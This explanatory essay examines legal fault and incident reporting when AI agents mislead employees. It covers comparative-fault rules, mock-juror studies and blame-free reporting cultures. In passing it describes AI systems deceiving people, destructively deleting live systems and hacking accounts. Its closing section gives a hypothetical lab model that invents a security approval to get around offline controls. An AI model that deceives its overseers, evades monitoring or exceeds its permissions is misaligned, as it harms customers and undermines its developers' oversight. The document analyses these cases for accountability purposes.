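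## How fault is divided among several parties

The customers in the release engineer's case may be able to show that several parties were careless: the engineer who approved the code, the company that let code reach every customer on a single approval, and the security firm that ran the agent. In most American states, a jury then gives each party a percentage of the fault, and the judge works out how much of the $1 million each one pays. The AI agent gets no percentage because the law doesn't treat it as a person, though many people think it deserves some of the blame. Depending on who is assigned the agent's share, the company might owe less than half of the loss or all of it.

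### Percentages and thresholds

Comparative fault divides responsibility for a loss by percentage among those at fault. In its simplest form, the claimant bears their own percentage, so a customer who lost $100,000 and was 10% at fault recovers $90,000. A few states keep an older rule, contributory negligence, under which a claimant who was even 1% at fault recovers nothing. Most states bar only claimants whose share of the fault reaches a threshold, usually 50% or 51%.

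Other rules decide what each defendant owes. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own percentage, so the claimant doesn't recover the share of a defendant that has no money. Under joint and several liability, the claimant may recover the whole award from any one liable party, which must then pursue the others for their shares. Many states also compromise by applying joint and several liability only to a defendant whose share of fault reaches a threshold.

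English law has no such thresholds. Parties who caused the same damage are each liable for all of it, and a court can divide the compensation between them afterwards. A claimant's own carelessness reduces the award in a negligence case but doesn't automatically cancel it.

### Adding the employee's share to the employer's

A Pennsylvania road accident shows how much a threshold can matter to an employer. In October 2014, Cleveland Johnson, who was drunk and had no valid licence, hit a pedestrian while driving a car that a trade union had issued to his wife, Tina, its employee. The pedestrian, Keith Spencer, suffered permanent brain injuries. According to Midpage's case summary *Spencer, K. v. Johnson C* (2021), the jury assigned 36% of the fault to Cleveland, 19% to Tina and 45% to the union, and awarded about $12.98 million.

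Pennsylvania's Fair Share Act makes most defendants liable only for their own share of the fault, but a defendant with at least 60% of the fault is liable for the whole award. The union's 45% share came to about $5.8 million before interest. If it was also liable for Tina's 19%, its share was 64% and it owed the whole award.

The trial judge refused to add Tina's share of the fault to the union's, because the jury had never specifically found that she was acting in the course of her work. She had driven the car to a family gathering. The state's Superior Court reversed. Panella (2021), in *Spencer v. Johnson*, noted that the union had barely monitored how staff used its cars, and that its manager admitted it had no formal way of knowing if an outsider was driving one. The court resolved the ambiguity in favour of Spencer, who had won the verdict, because the evidence could support a finding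 that Tina was acting as an employee. It did not add Cleveland's 36%, since he didn't work for the union.

Adding the employee's share of fault to the company's should be easier in the release engineer's case, because approving code is plainly part of the job. Once the shares are combined, the company gains little against its customers by blaming the engineer. If it persuades the jury to move 20 percentage points from itself to the engineer, the combined share stays the same. The move might still help if the company later tries to make the engineer repay the loss.

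The Superior Court's second, more contentious reason was that the Fair Share Act applies only when the claimant's own negligence is at issue, and nobody had accused Spencer of negligence. In 2023, the lawyers Coyle and Phillips objected that neither side had argued this and that it conflicted with earlier rulings. By then, courts had split over whether it was binding, and Pennsylvania's Supreme Court had not settled the question. If the second reason is right, blameless customers in Pennsylvania could recover all their damages from a careless employer whose share of the fault was far below 60%.

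### What mock jurors did with the AI system's share

Real verdict forms don't list AI systems, so they can't show how much fault jurors would have assigned to one. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* with 199 Americans recruited online to act as jurors. After being taught a simplified legal test of fault, each participant judged two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript, and the deletion of business data.

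The experiment had three phases. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the AI system's deployer, its user, and the system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide it again among the other three. Finally, the researchers explained the rules on who pays, and participants divided the fault once more while a calculator showed the resulting sums.

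Of the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check in both cases, 36% gave the AI system some fault in at least one. In the second phase, that fault had to go somewhere. Nguyen and colleagues use "blame leakage" for its shift to the user or the victim instead of the deployer, and they measure it in two ways. They illustrate the measures with three participants who had given the same first answer in the manuscript case: 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. Their second answers were quite different:

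| What the participant did with the AI system's 15% | Victim | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave it all to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Increased the other three shares in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Moved it, and some of the deployer's share, to the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% |

The absolute measure treats the top row as the standard, so it counts leakage whenever the victim's or user's share rises by more than a small tolerance. By this measure, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI system, or 73%. The proportional measure uses the middle row as the standard and counts only what goes beyond ordinary rescaling. It finds leakage in 26 of 95 answers, or 27%. (It leaves out two answers that gave the AI system all the fault, because they left nothing to rescale.)

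The 73% figure depends on the idea that a deployer should absorb all of its AI system's fault, a view Nguyen and colleagues don't necessarily endorse. About a quarter of the answers that blamed the AI system came from the kidnapping and weight-loss cases, which the researchers designed so that the deployer had no part in causing the harm. Moving the blame to the user in those cases seems reasonable.

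The 27% figure is better evidence that people shift blame unfairly, because simple rescaling cannot produce it. But no comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI system still on the list, so some participants may have changed their minds for other reasons. They hadn't forgotten their earlier answers, because they could still see them.

The participants also differed from a real jury. They all had university degrees, and each read a one-paragraph description without hearing lawyers' arguments or discussing the case with others. Deliberation might correct the leakage or spread it. A real jury would also skip the first phase, since nobody would ask it to assign the AI system a share of the fault.

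None of the cases involved an employee manipulated by an AI system, so the results apply to the release engineer only by analogy. They seem most relevant when the employer's own assistant deceives the engineer, because the engineer is then the assistant's user. The user gained blame by the absolute measure in 48 of the 71 answers with leakage. An engineer deceived by someone else's agent is neither that agent's user nor, in the customers' lawsuit, the victim.

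In the last phase, few participants changed their findings enough to cross a threshold. When the researchers had explained a rule with a threshold, 10 of 258 answers crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 when they had not. One participant cut the victim's share from 50% to 49%, just enough to save the victim's compensation, and gave almost the same explanation as before.

Nguyen and colleagues propose that careless deployers and users of generative AI should be jointly and severally liable. A victim could then collect from the deployer even if jurors had put too much blame on a user with no money. The proposal would not help when all the misplaced blame goes to the victim, as it did in 23 answers. It could also make an employer that carelessly used an AI assistant liable for the whole loss, even if the supplier was mostly at fault.

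### Dividing the release engineer's $1 million

Suppose that a jury would like to give the release engineer 10% of the fault, the company 30%, the security firm as deployer 40%, and the AI agent 20%. These figures are invented, and they assume that the customers did nothing wrong and that no developer is in the case. The jury can't give the agent a share, so its 20% has to go elsewhere:

| Treatment of the agent's 20% | Engineer | Company | Deployer | Company plus engineer |
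|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer absorbs it | 10% | 30% | 60% | 40% |
| The jury rescales the other shares | 12.5% | 37.5% | 50% | 50% |

Rescaling divides each remaining share by 0.8, because the humans' and companies' shares total 80%. Suppose also that state law makes any party with 50% or more of the fault liable for the whole award, and adds the engineer's share to the company's. If the deployer takes on the agent's share, the customers can collect at most $400,000 from the company. If the jury rescales the shares instead, the company's share rises to 50%, and the customers can collect the full $1 million from it.

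The extra $600,000 matters most if the security firm is insolvent. If the firm can pay, the company can recover $500,000 from it and ends up only $100,000 worse off than before. But if the firm has no money, the company bears the entire loss, even though there is no new evidence about how careful the company was.

Other rules produce different results from the same shares. The table shows the most that customers could collect from each business, though never more than $1 million in total:

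| Rule | If the deployer absorbs the agent's share | If the jury rescales |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability only | Company $400,000, deployer $600,000 | Company $500,000, deployer $500,000 |
| Whole award at 50% or more | Company $400,000, deployer $1 million | Company $1 million, deployer $1 million |
| Whole award at 60% or more | Company $400,000, deployer $1 million | Company $500,000, deployer $500,000 |
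| Joint and several liability for everyone | Company $1 million, deployer $1 million | Company $1 million, deployer $1 million |

With a 60% threshold, rescaling hurts the customers. The deployer's share of fault drops from 60% to 50%, so it is no longer liable for the full loss. If either business is insolvent, the customers recover only half of what they lost.

The company could do even worse if it sued the security firm itself, assuming it could establish a duty of care. The engineer's carelessness would normally count against the company as claimant too. In a state that bars claimants who are 50% at fault, the company would recover $600,000 if the deployer absorbed the agent's share, and nothing if the jury rescaled the shares.

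American law gives some support to both treatments. Nguyen and colleagues point out that courts and legislatures usually rescale the other parties' shares when one party can't pay. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v Schlossman* (1983), a California court turned the solvent parties' shares of 10% and 40% into 20% and 80%. But an insolvent party was a legal person that committed its own wrong. The comparison with an employee supports the other treatment, because an employer takes on its employee's entire share, as the union did with Tina's. It is an open question whether an American court would do the same for an AI agent.

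It is probably better to ask jurors why they blamed the agent. If they think it behaved badly because the security firm left it unmonitored, they are blaming the firm, so the 20% should go to it. If they think nobody could have prevented the agent's behaviour, giving the 20% to the deployer makes the deployer pay without fault, and rescaling the other shares makes all the remaining parties do so. Jurors can avoid this problem by dividing fault only among the humans and companies from the start.

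Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, doubt that courts can separate human and AI contributions when the two are closely intertwined. They would replace inquiries into causation with strict liability or no-fault compensation schemes. Their argument seems more persuasive for a document that an engineer and an assistant wrote together over several weeks than for the four false accounts, where logs could show which messages the agent sent and when the engineer approved the code. Deciding how much each contribution should count is harder, but juries already do this when two careless drivers collide.

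### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had limited control over fails. Just as a car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the passengers, the damage to the person's reputation protects the system's. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) gives the example of an operator blamed for approving a medical triage category they had no means of checking.

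*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) quotes Elish on Air France 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot had not malfunctioned by the standards of its certification, so the pilots were the only part of the system left to blame. The paper argues that requiring a "human in the loop" of an AI system can similarly shift liability onto users and contractors. A company could do this to the release engineer by requiring the engineer's approval, setting targets that leave no time for a proper review, and then using that approval to blame the engineer.

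The AI system can also take the blame. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) describes the reverse of Elish's idea, in which people explain a failure by looking only at the model, which protects the institutions behind it. Some blame leakage may begin this way. Someone who has blamed the agent for the four false accounts, without asking who gave it internet access, may blame the engineer once the law rules out holding the agent responsible.

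In some experiments people blame the human more, and in others they blame the AI system more. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told 50 people about a user who asked an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI system's blame at 78 and the user's at 45. Another group, who read that the user had ordered the hacking, rated the AI system's blame at 47 and the user's at 87.

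*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026) reports the opposite tendency when a human and an AI system share responsibility for a mistake and it is unclear which of them caused it. People held the human more responsible than a member of an all-human team doing the same work. The results may differ because Carro and Lagnado told participants exactly who had chosen the harmful method. A deceived employee therefore has good reason to establish early which messages the AI system wrote.

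Carro and Lagnado also reversed the roles, so that the AI system gave the instruction and the human did the hacking. Participants judged the human to be more of a cause, even when the human did exactly what the AI system had done in the original story. This result counts against the release engineer, who also carried out the harmful act. But the human in the story knew the act was hacking, while the engineer thought the code fixed a bug.

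Participants saw the user as less of a cause when the story included the developer, but they did not see the AI system as less of one. If jurors think similarly, a defendant who used an AI system might benefit from having the developer in court, even if the claim against the developer is weak.

### Amazon's "user error"

An outage at Amazon shows how a company can describe a failure that involved both an employee and an AI tool, though not manipulation. In December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud business was interrupted for 13 hours. According to Financial Times sources cited by GeekWire, engineers had let Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". In a February 2026 statement, Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same could have happened with any developer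 tool. It added that the problem had affected one service in one region.

Both accounts can be true. Someone may have given the agent too much access, and the agent may then have made a destructive choice. Amazon's label covers only the human mistake. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that the company's AI tools had operator-level permissions and that Amazon had not required a second person to review their changes. Amazon says it has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, a sensible fix that suggests the process was also at fault.

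The other outage is closer to the case of a misled employee. In March 2026, after problems with its shopping site, Amazon said that in one incident an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon again referred to user error and said the cause was "unrelated to AI", though it acknowledged that its systems had let the error spread too far. Its claim about the cause is hard to reconcile with the AI tool's bad advice. The outdated wiki was also a cause, but Amazon was responsible for both the wiki and the tool.

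*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that the reference disappeared before a meeting about them. Amazon disputes much of the coverage and says none of the incidents involved AI-written code. It also sells AI coding tools, so it has a commercial reason to prefer "user error" to "AI error". None of these accounts mentions a lawsuit or any discipline of the engineers, so they are evidence of how a company explains a failure, not of how a court would divide the fault.

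### When the nearest person deserves the blame

Sometimes the person closest to the failure was careless. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to update a website. After a small setup mistake on his new laptop, the agent deleted the live site, including a database with years of course material. Grigorev eventually restored the data. He wrote that he had relied on the agent too much and had removed safety checks by letting it carry out changes from start to finish.

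Grigorev's account of his own fault is convincing because he had a real choice. He could have set the agent to ask permission before acting, and reviewed its changes before it made them. The triage operator had no comparable way to check. Grigorev's admission doesn't prove that the agent was well designed, but letting it change a live database unsupervised would have been careless even with a better design.

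The release engineer's hypothetical 10% share is for some carelessness, since an engineer who reviewed the code properly should get no share of the fault. A jury could fairly assign 30% or more to an engineer who knowingly skipped a quick scan that would have caught the malware.

To tell these cases apart, a court needs to know what the release engineer could see when approving the code. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* recommends logs that record this as well as the decision. The log would include the four messages, any public warning about the code, and whether the screen displayed a scan result. It would help an engineer who had no sign of trouble and count heavily against one who saw a failed scan and released the code anyway.

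## How punishment changes what employees report

A log of what the release engineer saw is useful only if somebody at the company knows to look at it, and the engineer may be the first person who can tell them. If the engineer realises an hour after approving the code that the four accounts were fake, a quick report might let the company withdraw the release before most customers install it. But reporting it could also lead to dismissal or a demand for repayment. A company that punishes deceived employees may therefore hear about deceptions later, or not at all.

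### A model of the choice to report

A simple model illustrates the problem, though its numbers are invented. Suppose that a mistake costs an employee S if they report it, where S is the punishment. If they conceal it, they pay nothing unless someone finds out, which happens with probability d. They then pay S plus an extra penalty, C, for the concealment. Concealment costs d(S + C) on average, so a purely self-interested employee reports when

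S < d(S + C), which means d > S / (S + C)

If S and C are both 10, the employee reports only if discovery is more than 50% likely. Cutting S to 1 lowers that threshold to about 9%, and so does raising C to 100 while leaving S at 10. Leniency towards mistakes and severity towards cover-ups therefore both encourage reporting.

The model leaves out conscience and loyalty, which lead some people to report whatever the consequences. It also leaves out shame, which can keep people quiet even when nobody would punish them. And it assumes that the employee knows about the mistake, but an engineer who still believes in the four accounts doesn't know there is anything to report.

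### Protecting pilots who report

Aviation has the longest experience of deliberately reducing the punishment people face for what they report. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can fine pilots and suspend their licences, so pilots have reason not to report their own mistakes to it. Since 1975 it has had a voluntary reporting programme, and the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that the reports go to NASA instead. NASA removes the names and sends each reporter a time-stamped slip as proof of filing. According to NASA, the analysts who read the reports include retired controllers and active and retired pilots.

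The FAA may still learn of the violation in some other way and find that the pilot broke the rules. But it will not impose a fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA had not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
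- The person sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

Besides lowering S, this lets pilots report to NASA without revealing themselves to the FAA, and the slip protects them if the FAA finds out about the mistake anyway. A self-interested pilot should therefore report any mistake that meets the conditions, however small the chance that the FAA would discover it.

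NASA passes on reports of accidents and crimes with the names attached. A software company that copied these exclusions would protect a deceived engineer who almost released malware, but perhaps not one whose release had already cost customers $1 million.

"Inadvertent" is also narrower than it sounds. Rotor & Wing International describes *Ferguson v NTSB* (1982) as, until recently, the "gold standard" for interpreting the phrase. A federal appeals court held in that case that an act is not inadvertent if it results from a purposeful choice. Someone who knocks over a cup of coffee while turning suddenly has acted inadvertently, but someone who put the cup on the edge of the table has not, even if they didn't want it to spill. By analogy, an engineer who misses well-hidden malware would qualify for protection, but one who decides to skip the scan would not.

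### What happened to reporting in Denmark

In 1997 a freedom of information request forced Denmark's aviation authority to reveal the contents of pilots' reports. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half the 1996 level, according to a presentation for the authority (Christensen, 2007).

In 2001 the Danish parliament passed a law that made reporting compulsory, confidential and non-punitive for aviation events that may have affected safety but did not end in an accident. *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* notes that anyone who breaks the confidentiality commits an offence. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) said that reports of flight events had risen by more than 75%. The aviation authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002. About a quarter concerned air traffic control, including many events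 of types nobody had reported before. The reports revealed many cases in which an aircraft or vehicle might have strayed onto a runway, and the authority and the air traffic services took action on them.

Immunity alone can't explain the large increase, because the same law also made reporting mandatory and kept the reports confidential. If the authority measured the 75% increase from the low 1998 figures, reporting recovered to only about 88% of its 1996 level.

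In 2000 the Dutch authorities prosecuted three air traffic controllers over a 1998 runway incident at Schiphol airport. Flight International cites the Dutch air traffic control agency's experience of incident reporting afterwards as evidence that such cases teach staff to avoid drawing attention to themselves. Dekker and Laursen write that there was a huge increase in reports in every reporting system that became confidential.

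These are all before-and-after comparisons, so something else might have changed at the same time. Still, unrelated changes are unlikely to explain why reports kept falling after exposure and rising after protection. It is less clear how much of the effect comes from punishment, since the Danish fall followed publicity rather than a new penalty.

### Why more reports need not mean more errors

A manager who sees reports rise by 75% might conclude that the staff have become careless. But the number of reports depends on two things:

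reports = errors × share of errors reported

A hospital ward whose staff make 100 errors and report 20% of them will have 20 reports. A ward whose staff make 60 errors and report 80% will have 48, so it will look more than twice as dangerous even though it is safer.

In the 1990s, Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson studied medication errors in eight hospital units. She expected well-led nursing teams to make fewer errors, but the figures showed more, even after she allowed for how ill the patients were. Another researcher, who had not seen the error figures, then observed the units and interviewed the nurses, and found large differences in how willing people were to talk about mistakes. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) describes a nurse in one of the more punitive units who felt treated like a naughty toddler after making a mistake. Managers in the more supportive units discussed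 their own mistakes with staff. Edmondson concluded that the better-led teams were probably admitting more errors rather than making more.

She calls this openness "psychological safety", the belief that people can speak up without suffering for it. But eight units is a small sample, and nobody assigned the managers at random.

Later research has not settled the matter. *Psychological safety and patient safety* (Montgomery, Chalili and colleagues, 2025) found only nine studies that compared psychological safety with an objective measure of patient safety, and only five of these found a significant relationship. In two of the five, teams with more psychological safety reported fewer errors, the opposite of Edmondson's result. Both results could be right, because an open team may report a larger share of its errors and also learn to make fewer. But since this explanation fits either result,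 a count of reports alone can't test it.

In one of the nine studies, staff in a radiation oncology department considered five versions of an incident involving a patient with a pacemaker, some closer to disaster than others. Psychological safety had a stronger effect on their willingness to report when the patient had come closer to harm. It may therefore do least to encourage reports of mild near-misses, which are the easiest to forget. Doctors felt the most psychologically safe of any group in the department, but other staff were more likely to use the reporting system.

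To find out whether punishment reduces reporting, researchers need a count of errors that does not depend on people reporting them. They also need comparable groups, ideally formed by choosing at random which employees face punishment. Otherwise, they could compare a department that changed its policy with a similar one that did not. The hospital studies mostly measured teams only once, so good managers may explain both the openness and the safety.

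### Injuries that workers keep to themselves

Researchers get closer to an independent count of workplace injuries by asking workers directly. *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* (Kyung, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 20 American studies and found that between 20% and 91% of injured or ill workers had not reported their injury or illness to their managers or to a compensation programme. The range is so wide partly because the studies asked different questions. The lowest figure comes from apprentice carpenters asked about their whole careers, and the highest from nursing-home staff who had back pain in the previous three months and could have claimed compensation.

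Twelve of the studies asked workers why they had kept quiet, and workers in all twelve cited fear. They worried about losing their jobs, missing promotions, or getting a reputation for carelessness. But many also said that reporting took too long, that they didn't know how to do it, or that the injury was too minor to mention. The study of 1,020 apprentice carpenters found less reporting where employers disciplined people who got hurt. Almost all of this research is cross-sectional, meaning it measured everything at one time, and employers who discipline injured workers may also discourage reports in other ways.

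*Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms* cites research by Probst and colleagues that compared organisations with good and poor attitudes to safety. Where attitudes were poor, 81% of the injuries that should have been reported were not, compared with 47% where attitudes were good. A company that stops punishing people should therefore expect them to report more, but still to leave much unreported.

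Reporting an injury is an imperfect comparison for reporting a deception. An injured worker may receive medical care or compensation for reporting, while a deceived employee usually gains only a clear conscience. The deceived employee may also feel more foolish. These differences suggest that being deceived could be harder to admit than being injured, although none of these studies tested that.

### Punishing people who fail phishing tests

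Many companies already punish employees for being deceived, at least in tests. CREST, a British research centre on security threats, surveyed people who run security awareness programmes and found that over 90% of their organisations used some form of sanction. These sanctions covered security in general. According to CREST's *Phishing your staff*, 63% of organisations informed the employee's line manager, 42% took disciplinary action, 32% reduced the employee's access to systems, and 15% named and shamed people. *How to address the repeat phishing simulation offender* (Monsanto, 2024) lists dismissal, group punishments and a conversation with the chief executive among the responses to repeated failure.

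CREST also ran a laboratory experiment in which participants who fell for a phishing email lost part of their performance pay, had to take a training course, or saw a brief training message. All three groups became better at resisting phishing than a control group. However, people who lost pay reported more anxiety and a heavier mental workload, and thought their treatment was less fair. The brief message did not have these side effects.

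*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) describes a larger trial at a Swiss company with about 60,000 employees. Researchers randomly assigned 4,554 of them to nine groups and sent each person three simulated phishing emails over three months. In one group, anyone who entered a password got an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that another failure would mean compulsory training. Among people who failed at least one test, 14.0% of this group failed two, compared with 23.6% of the control group, and 1.5% (about two people) failed all three, compared with 7.9% (about ten people) of the control group.

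The researchers chose the groups at random, so this is good evidence that the warning changed behaviour, but weaker evidence that fear was the reason. Nobody told the control group that they had failed, so the warning was a reminder as well as a threat. Employees who got voluntary training and no threat did about as well at protecting their passwords, and the researchers concluded that the reminder was probably what helped. *Does penalty help people learn to detect phishing emails?* reports another experiment, in which penalties for wrong decisions had no significant effect on detection in most conditions.

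All of these experiments tested whether penalties stop people from falling for phishing, but none tested whether penalties stop people from admitting it afterwards. CREST acknowledges that nobody had directly tested some common criticisms of simulated phishing, including the claim that blame reduces reporting. Yet its guide for employers says that people who fear punishment are unlikely to report quickly, if at all. The claim is plausible, and the aviation evidence supports it, but the phishing research does not justify stating it so confidently.

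Simulated phishing would be a good way to test how punishment affects reporting, because the company knows who clicked. It could tell a randomly chosen half of its departments that failures will go on employees' records, then send everyone the same emails. Among employees who clicked, it could compare how many in each group reported it and how soon.

### Silence without punishment

People also keep quiet when nobody has threatened to punish them. Distler (2023), in *The Influence of Context on Response to Spear-Phishing Attacks*, observed 14 university employees at their desks while they received a simulated phishing email in the name of the professor who led their group. Those who fell for it told nobody. Their silence may not have come from fear of discipline, because the university's regular phishing tests sent people who clicked to a page about warning signs. The study is very small,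 but it fits the idea that shame, or simply getting on with the day, can keep people from reporting.

Some employees don't know where to report. *When technology is not enough* (2025) describes interviews at an industrial organisation where most people felt safe reporting phishing and knew about the button for it in their email program. Most were unsure how to report anything else, or what was worth reporting. This could be a particular problem with AI agents, because an engineer misled by comments on a code-sharing site, or by the company's own assistant, has no suspicious email to forward.

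Rewarding people for reporting may not help much either. In the Swiss trial, some employees could earn a box of chocolates for correctly reporting a phishing email, and they reported no more than the control group did. One told the interviewers that people shouldn't need a reward for doing the right thing.

Reporting seems to depend heavily on a few people. In the American university data, Hydari and colleagues found that employees who had reported one simulated email reported the next 43% of the time, compared with 4% for everyone else. A company that humiliates a regular reporter over a single mistake may lose many future warnings.

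### The case for punishment

Somebody who favours punishment can accept all of this and still object that the model assumes the mistake has already happened, when the main purpose of punishment is to prevent mistakes. An engineer who could lose their job for skipping a scan has a strong reason to run it. The Swiss trial and CREST's experiment both found fewer failures among people who faced a consequence.

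Tests without consequences may also make people careless. Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking on one simulated email raised the chance of clicking on the next by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, after allowing for some people being more prone to click. They suggest that employees may learn that nothing bad happens when they click. One Swiss employee said he had been completely sure that two of the emails were bad but had opened them anyway.

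The best argument for punishment is that a company with good records can punish mistakes and still hear about them. The threshold S / (S + C) is below 100% if there is any extra penalty for concealment, so a self-interested employee who is certain to be discovered will report the mistake no matter how severe the punishment for it. The release engineer's name is on the approval, and a customer whose computer stops working will complain. Money sent to a fraudster eventually shows up as missing.

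Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much reporting falls. Suppose that a company's staff make 100 mistakes a year, that a reported mistake costs $1,000 to put right, and that a concealed one grows into a $10,000 problem. Suppose also that punishment would cut the mistakes to 60, roughly the proportional drop in repeat failures in the Swiss trial:

| Policy | Mistakes | Share reported | Total cost |
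|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 100 | 80% | $280,000 |
| Punishment, and staff report as before | 60 | 80% | $168,000 |
| Punishment, and staff report less | 60 | 50% | $330,000 |

In this example, punishment saves money as long as staff still report at least 59% of their mistakes. The figures are invented, but they show why we need an experiment that estimates how far punishment reduces reporting. None of the phishing trials does this, although they do estimate how far mistakes fall.

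Another weakness of the argument from discovery is that discovery may come too late. An investigation may well lead to the engineer next week, but by then the malware will have spread. The Maltese controller's bank could cancel the €45,000 transfer because he rang as soon as he discovered the fraud. An employee who expects to be sacked has a reason to delay reporting and hope that everything will turn out fine.

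The argument hardly works for near-misses. If an engineer approves malicious code and quietly withdraws it ten minutes later, no customer complains and nobody investigates. With a 5% chance of discovery and C at 10, the engineer reports only if S is below about 0.5, and even an awkward meeting could exceed that.

The penalties in these trials were also light. The effects of compulsory training and a lost bonus are little guide to those of dismissal or a $1 million debt, which might frighten people into greater care or into silence. Some of the benefit also seems available without any penalty. Hydari and colleagues found that the effect of one click on the next largely disappeared when the page employees saw after clicking included an emotional appeal or an explicit request to report. The evidence therefore supports a prompt, mildly uncomfortable reminder much better than harsh punishment.

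### Just culture

Companies do not have to choose between punishing every mistake and punishing none. A just culture is a policy that does not punish honest error but still punishes recklessness and concealment. In the model, it keeps S low for most mistakes and C high. A common version, associated with the American safety consultant David Marx, separates three kinds of conduct:

| Conduct | Usual response | What the release engineer might have done |
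|---|---|---|
| Human error: a slip or misjudgement by someone trying to do the job properly | Support the person and fix the process | Reviewed the change and missed well-hidden malware |
| Risky habit: a shortcut whose danger the person no longer notices | Coach the person and remove the reason for the shortcut | Skipped the scan, as the whole team does when a release is late |
| Recklessness: ignoring a serious risk that the person recognises | Discipline | Read a credible warning that the code was malware and released it without checking |

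The response depends on the employee's conduct, not the size of the loss. An engineer who ignored the warning would face discipline even if the malware failed.

Managers often apply a substitution test, in which they ask whether another competent person with the same training and information might have done the same. It helps protect against hindsight, but it works better for errors than for habits. If everybody on the team skips the scan, anyone who skips it passes the test, even though the company needs to stop the practice.

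The hardest line to draw is between a risky habit and recklessness. A manager applying just culture could reasonably have treated John Hind's choice not to check his managing director's payments as a risky habit, because Hind does not seem to have seen any danger in it. The manager might then have asked why a finance director felt unable to question his boss. The tribunal was deciding only a contract claim, so it had no reason to ask what would make the next finance director speak up.

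### Who draws the line

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and one of just culture's best-known critics, argues that who decides whether an act was reckless matters more than where the line is drawn. Whoever decides usually does so after learning how badly things turned out. In most companies that person is a manager, who may have set the deadline that led the engineer to skip the scan.

Aviation has tried to divide this power among several groups. Stastny, Garin and colleagues, who wrote an industry guide to just culture, included regulators, airline captains and air traffic officials. Under the FAA's programme, one body receives the reports and another punishes, but the FAA still decides whether a violation was inadvertent. A software company could similarly ask a panel of other engineers to classify the conduct before they learn how much damage it caused.

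Doubt about the line can undo much of the benefit of a lenient policy. Suppose that an honest error costs an employee 1 and recklessness costs 50, and that the employee thinks there is a 20% chance that a manager will call an honest error reckless. The expected punishment for reporting is:

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 50 = 10.8

With C at 10, the employee now reports only if the chance of discovery is above about 52%. That is slightly worse than in the original example, where the company gave every mistake a punishment of 10. The written policy would be fair but would still discourage employees from reporting. Publishing anonymised examples of past decisions might help by showing employees how managers had actually treated people.

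Other critics worry that just culture is too forgiving. Customers who have lost $1 million may not be satisfied to hear that the engineer had a bad habit and has been coached. The best answer is that someone should still be accountable, but often it should be the manager who knew about the skipped scans and let them continue. A company that coaches its engineers but never holds their managers accountable has only partly adopted just culture.

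A just culture policy also binds only the company that adopts it. It can't stop a customer from suing the engineer or a prosecutor from bringing charges, as happened to the Dutch controllers. It may not even prevent a lawsuit in the company's own name, since insurers may sue without asking the company, as they did in *Lister*. An engineer deciding whether to report a $1 million mistake would be wise to ask whether the promise not to punish includes a promise not to seek repayment, and whether the insurer has agreed to it.

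## Reporting near-misses inside AI laboratories

When an AI laboratory's own model misleads an employee, perhaps only one person there will recognise what happened, and nobody outside may ever hear of it. A near-miss here is when an employee acts, or almost acts, on a model's manipulation and no serious harm follows. Suppose a researcher is supervising an internal model in a test environment without internet access. The model can't finish its task offline, so it writes that the security team has approved a temporary connection. The researcher opens one, has doubts, finds no record of approval, and closes it after twenty minutes, by which time the model has downloaded one public file.

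The laboratory's logs would record the message and the connection, but only the researcher can explain why the message was convincing and what later made them doubt it. That makes the researcher the best witness but also a possible suspect, because they opened the connection without checking. A colleague who got the same message and stopped just before opening the connection would have less to fear, but would leave almost nothing in the logs.

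### Which near-misses a laboratory must report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists four kinds, three of which involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The fourth is a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour. The law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), adds that the deception counts only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

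The law can therefore cover a near-miss. The researcher's model used an invented approval to get around its developer's controls during ordinary work, which fits most of the definition. The last condition, a material increase in catastrophic risk, is harder to meet. The law defines "catastrophic" as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident, and downloading one public file is nowhere near that. The laboratory's safety team might reply that a model that invents a security clearance is alarming whatever it downloads, but a company that would rather not report can easily argue that the risk did not materially increase.

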